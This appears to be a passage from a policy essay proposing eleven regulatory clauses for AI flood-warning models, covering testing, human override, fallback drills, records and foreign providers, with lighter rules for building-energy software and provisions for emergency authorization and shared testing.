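Weather agencies have come closest to addressing control. WMO's *AI for Weather Prediction* (2025), the statement from a conference in Abu Dhabi, says that AI supporting critical services "must be auditable, adaptable and sustainable". It doesn't say who would audit the AI, and the participants expressed only a "strong interest" in developing common principles. ITU, WMO and other UN bodies are also working on standards and governance frameworks through a joint initiative on AI and natural hazards, according to WMO's *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems*. Such standards become binding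 only when a law or contract requires them.

WMO's new regulations on early warnings legally bind governments but not companies. Members "shall" operate early warning services and designate official providers with clearly defined responsibilities (WMO, 2026). In August, WMO asked members to list those providers in an international register. It says the aim is to set minimum common requirements while avoiding unnecessary conflict with national laws. When a government designates a flood-warning provider, it can attach conditions, which could include rules on AI.

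### Eleven clauses for a flood-warning service

Suppose a national weather service with 12 river forecasters wants to use a flood model that a foreign company runs on its own servers. A safety regulator outside the weather service enforces the law. The figures in the table are invented and show working days spent in the first year.

| Clause | Mistake it prevents | Who checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
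| Scope | A dangerous use escapes the rules | Regulator | 5 days |
| Approval after testing | A model with good average scores misses big floods | Outside tester | 150 days |
| Named official | Everyone blames someone else | National auditor | 5 days |
| Qualified staff | Forecasters don't know the model's weak points | Regional forecasting centre | 36 days |
| Power to override | A forecaster sees an error but can't act | Monthly review by the service | 12 days, some false alarms |
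| Tested fallback | Warnings stop when the model stops | Regulator, through drills | 24 days, upkeep of the old model |
| Records | Nobody can tell what went wrong | Regulator, by sampling | 20 days |
| Notice of updates | A new version is worse in one valley | The service | 40 days |
| Incident reports | The same fault causes harm twice | Independent investigator | 15 days |
| Remedy | Victims get nothing | Courts | Public money or a levy |
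| Periodic review | The climate or the river changes, but the approval doesn't | Regulator | 60 days every third year |

The first-year total is 307 days, or about 1.4 full-time staff at 220 working days each. In later years it falls to about 150 days, including a third of the time each review takes.

The scope clause would cover any system whose failure could foreseeably kill or seriously injure people before anyone corrected it. This would include public flood-warning models, which the EU's AI Act leaves off its high-risk list. It would also include physics-based models, so that a service could not avoid the duties by keeping an old one.

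To be approved, the model would have to meet thresholds the service had published beforehand, in tests on years left out of its training data and in a live trial lasting at least one flood season. The approval would list the permitted uses. For example, it might allow the model to issue warnings up to three days ahead but not to cancel them.

One named official would sign the approval and set the probability at which the service issues a warning. The official would also have to explain that threshold at a public meeting in the affected valleys. Clutton-Brock and colleagues suggest paying civil society participants who sit on government AI committees. Paying residents to attend the public meeting would help too, since a shopkeeper may not be able to afford an afternoon away from work. A published threshold could invite lawsuits, so the clause should protect anyone who departs from it in good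 faith and records their reasons.

Each forecaster would have to pass a yearly assessment on this particular model and practise forecasting without it. The forecaster on duty could immediately issue a warning that contradicted the model's output, but would need a second person's agreement to cancel one that the output supported. The service could not discipline anyone for an honest override that turned out to be wrong.

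Twice a year, without notice, the regulator would cut off part of the team from the model's forecasts. Those forecasters would work through a recorded storm using the fallback, while colleagues with the full system watched the real rivers. The fallback plan would also have to cover a lapsed contract or an order from the company's government to stop the service.

The EU requires users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short for floods. At one flood every 100 days, six months of logs would cover about two floods, while ten years would cover about 36. The river forecasts would need little storage. With 40 rivers, 50 forecasts for each, four runs a day and 40 time steps in each forecast, the service would save 320,000 numbers a day, or less than half a gigabyte a year. The rainfall maps that go into the model take up far more space, so the service could keep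 them only for days with a flood, a warning or an override, plus a random sample of quiet days.

The company would give 60 days' notice of an update and keep the old version running until the service had tested the new one. The service could check for unannounced changes without access to the model itself. Each week it would send in the data for ten past storms and compare the forecasts with those from the approved version. If the results differ, the company has probably changed something. A dishonest company could recognise the ten storms and run the old version only for them, so the service should pick them from a larger secret set. Models that use random numbers would need to use the same ones in every test.

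Forecasters would report near misses confidentially, as pilots do. The investigator would tell every other country that uses the model about any fault found in it, and the company's contract would have to allow this.

The remedy clause is the hardest to design, because charging the service only for missed floods would encourage it to warn too often. A fund financed by a levy on property insurance could instead pay for deaths and damaged homes in every flood, with or without a warning. If the service misses two floods in ten, this fund could cost up to five times as much as one that covered only missed floods. It could recover some of that money from the company if the model was defective.

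Approval would end after three years unless the regulator renewed it. The expiry date should fall in the dry season. If the regulator has not decided by then, forecasters should be allowed to keep using the model to add warnings, so that the delay does not deprive them of a good forecast.

### Lighter duties for a building-energy optimizer

An AI program that controls heating and cooling in one office block can waste money or make people uncomfortable, but it is unlikely to injure anyone. The owner would need to set temperature limits that the program can't change, provide an off switch and keep an ordinary thermostat as a backup. Checking these might take half a day. The program wouldn't need an outside test, a named public official or incident reports, and contract law could deal with a high energy bill.

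The same program would need stricter rules in a care home, where a fault during a heatwave could kill residents. The home should have a separate alarm for high indoor temperatures and test the fallback every spring.

A legal framework would also need to cover the combined effect of systems that are low-stakes in any single building. If one company's software switched 5 kilowatts of demand in each of 100,000 buildings at the same moment, total demand would change by 500 MW, more than the generation Spain lost in Granada in the last seconds before its 2025 blackout. The grid company should therefore limit the combined change and receive notice of software updates.

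### Whether existing law is enough

Grid companies have a fair case against a separate AI law, at least in North America, where they must already meet binding reliability standards. A second law requiring the same safety checks would only add paperwork.

A flood service may have much less law to rely on. A government could identify which of the eleven clauses existing law enforces, not counting voluntary guidance, and amend the weather law to add the rest. This would take less time than passing a general AI law, and the people enforcing it would already understand flood forecasts.

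### Delay and emergency authorization

Rules can delay or prevent the use of a life-saving tool. According to WMO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the World Meteorological Congress that 24 hours' notice of a hazard can reduce damage by up to 30%. Even if the reduction is smaller, a year's delay to a model that gives people an extra day's warning could still lead to expensive damage.

Besides approving models in stages, the law should allow emergency authorization, for example when a cyclone knocks out the weather service's computers on the same day that a company offers its model. The named official could authorize the model within hours, but forecasters could use it only to add warnings. They would still have to keep the usual records, and the service would have to tell the public that it had not tested the model locally.

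The emergency authorization would expire after 30 days and could be renewed once. Without a firm limit, a service could rely on it for years and never do the 150 days of testing.

### Small services and shared tests

Many countries could not carry out these duties alone. Down To Earth's *‘No one should die for lack of warning’* reports that, of 62 countries assessed, half had only basic capacity to monitor hazards and 16% had less than that. According to Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems*, 85 countries receive severe-weather forecasting through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

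A service with five forecasters might have 83 working days a year left after covering shifts and leave. Even with less training to do, it would need about 117 days in a normal year to comply with the clauses. If a regional centre took over the update tests and the periodic review, the service would need only 57 days. That is possible but tight, because the remaining 26 days also have to cover sickness.

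Countries could save more time by recognising each other's tests. If ten countries each spent 150 days testing the same model, testing would take 1,500 days in total. If one centre did the full test and each country spent 30 days on local checks, the total would be 450 days. Each country would still have to compare the forecasts with its own river gauges and set its own warning threshold.

Some of the evidence could come from a pilot study of AI river forecasting by WMO, Google and the weather services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam. The study covered different climates and types of river. Because Google took part, an outside tester should repeat the important results before other countries rely on them.

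If the centre overlooks a fault, all ten countries may approve the same faulty model. Each country should therefore be free to reject a test, and all ten should reconsider their approval after a serious incident in any one of them.

### A provider in another country

A national law may be hard to enforce against a company with no office or property in the country, but it binds the weather service. The law could forbid the service from buying a model unless the contract provides for access for testing, notice of updates, information about incidents and the right to publish bad results. An independent third party could hold a copy of the model and release it to the service if the company withdrew. A local court could enforce the contract more easily if the company had to name a representative in the country and deposit a bank guarantee.

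The company might refuse to allow testing, or raise its price. The participants in Abu Dhabi recognised that the business model "needs to work for all participants". A small country has little bargaining power, so several countries could negotiate one contract together. If the company still refused, the service could treat the company's forecasts as a reason to look more closely at a river, but not as an approved basis for warnings.

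If the model is free and open, there may be no provider to sign a contract. The service would have to take on the provider's duties, including testing new versions, or pay a regional centre to do so. But it could run the model on its own computers, where nobody else could change it.

Contracts also can't control forecasts that a foreign company publishes directly to the public, as Google does through Flood Hub. A government could block the website, but where the official service is weak, that might remove the only warning people get. It would be safer to ask the company to label its forecasts as unofficial and alert the weather service whenever it predicts a dangerous flood.
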